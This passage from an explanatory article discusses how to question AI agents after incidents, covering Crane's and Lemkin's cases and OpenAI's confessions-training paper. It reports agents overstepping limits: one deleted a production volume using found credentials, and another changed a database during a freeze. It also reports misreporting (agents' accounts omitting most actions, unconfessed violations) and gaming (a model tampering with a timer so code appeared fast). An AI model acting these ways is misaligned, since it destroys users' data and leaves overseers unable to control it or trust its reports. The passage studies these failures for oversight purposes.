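The user should stop the agent from making further changes before asking it anything. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair it. The user can then ask for a list of the commands the agent ran and the files it touched, in order and with their output. Someone has to check the list against the log, because agents' reports on their work leave out most of their actions.

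An agent's explanation depends on what it is asked. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the principles it had broken. Asking which credentials it had used and where it had found them would have led directly to the token. Neutral questions also avoid suggesting an answer or prompting the repeated admissions of fault that Goedecke thinks may make an agent's later work worse.

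Lemkin and Crane both got back data that had seemed lost for good, so a user in their position should try the restore function and contact the hosting company whatever the agent says.

Even an agent's statement about its motive can suggest an experiment. Crane's agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Engineers could rerun the session many times with a clear notice that the volume also served production. If the agent then stopped deleting the volume, the missing information would be a likely cause, and Railway could display such a notice. The experiment would show whether the notice changes the agent's behaviour, but it would not establish that the agent had held that belief in April.

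### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more dependable through training. Its December 2025 paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, describes a version of GPT-5 that answers a request as usual and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions.

During training, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to write outputs that score well. The method used two separate rewards, one based on the answer and the other based only on the honesty of the confession. Admitting to a shortcut did not lower the reward for the answer, so the model had nothing to gain by hiding it. In one example, the task required code that ran impossibly fast. The model cheated by tampering with the timer and said so in its confession.

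Averaged over the researchers' tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of its answers. The percentage is of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If a model broke the rules in 20 answers out of 100 and failed to confess in 4 of them, the rate would be 4 percent, but it would have left a fifth of its violations unconfessed. The researchers found that many of the failures to confess happened because the model was confused and did not realise it had done anything wrong. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, and confessing does not prevent the bad behaviour.

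OpenAI's model received the same kind of request whether or not it had misbehaved, so the request didn't imply that it had. Lemkin's question, by contrast, already described the offence. The reward for OpenAI's model also depended on accuracy, while nothing in Lemkin's chat penalised the agent for exaggerating.

Similar training might have led the Replit agent to report that it had broken the freeze right after running the push. It would have done much less to ensure that the remark about panic was true. A grader can check "I changed the database without permission" against the instructions and the commands, but nothing in the transcript can confirm or refute "I panicked". If the grader rewarded such statements for sounding candid, the model would learn to give candid-sounding motives, whether or not they were true.
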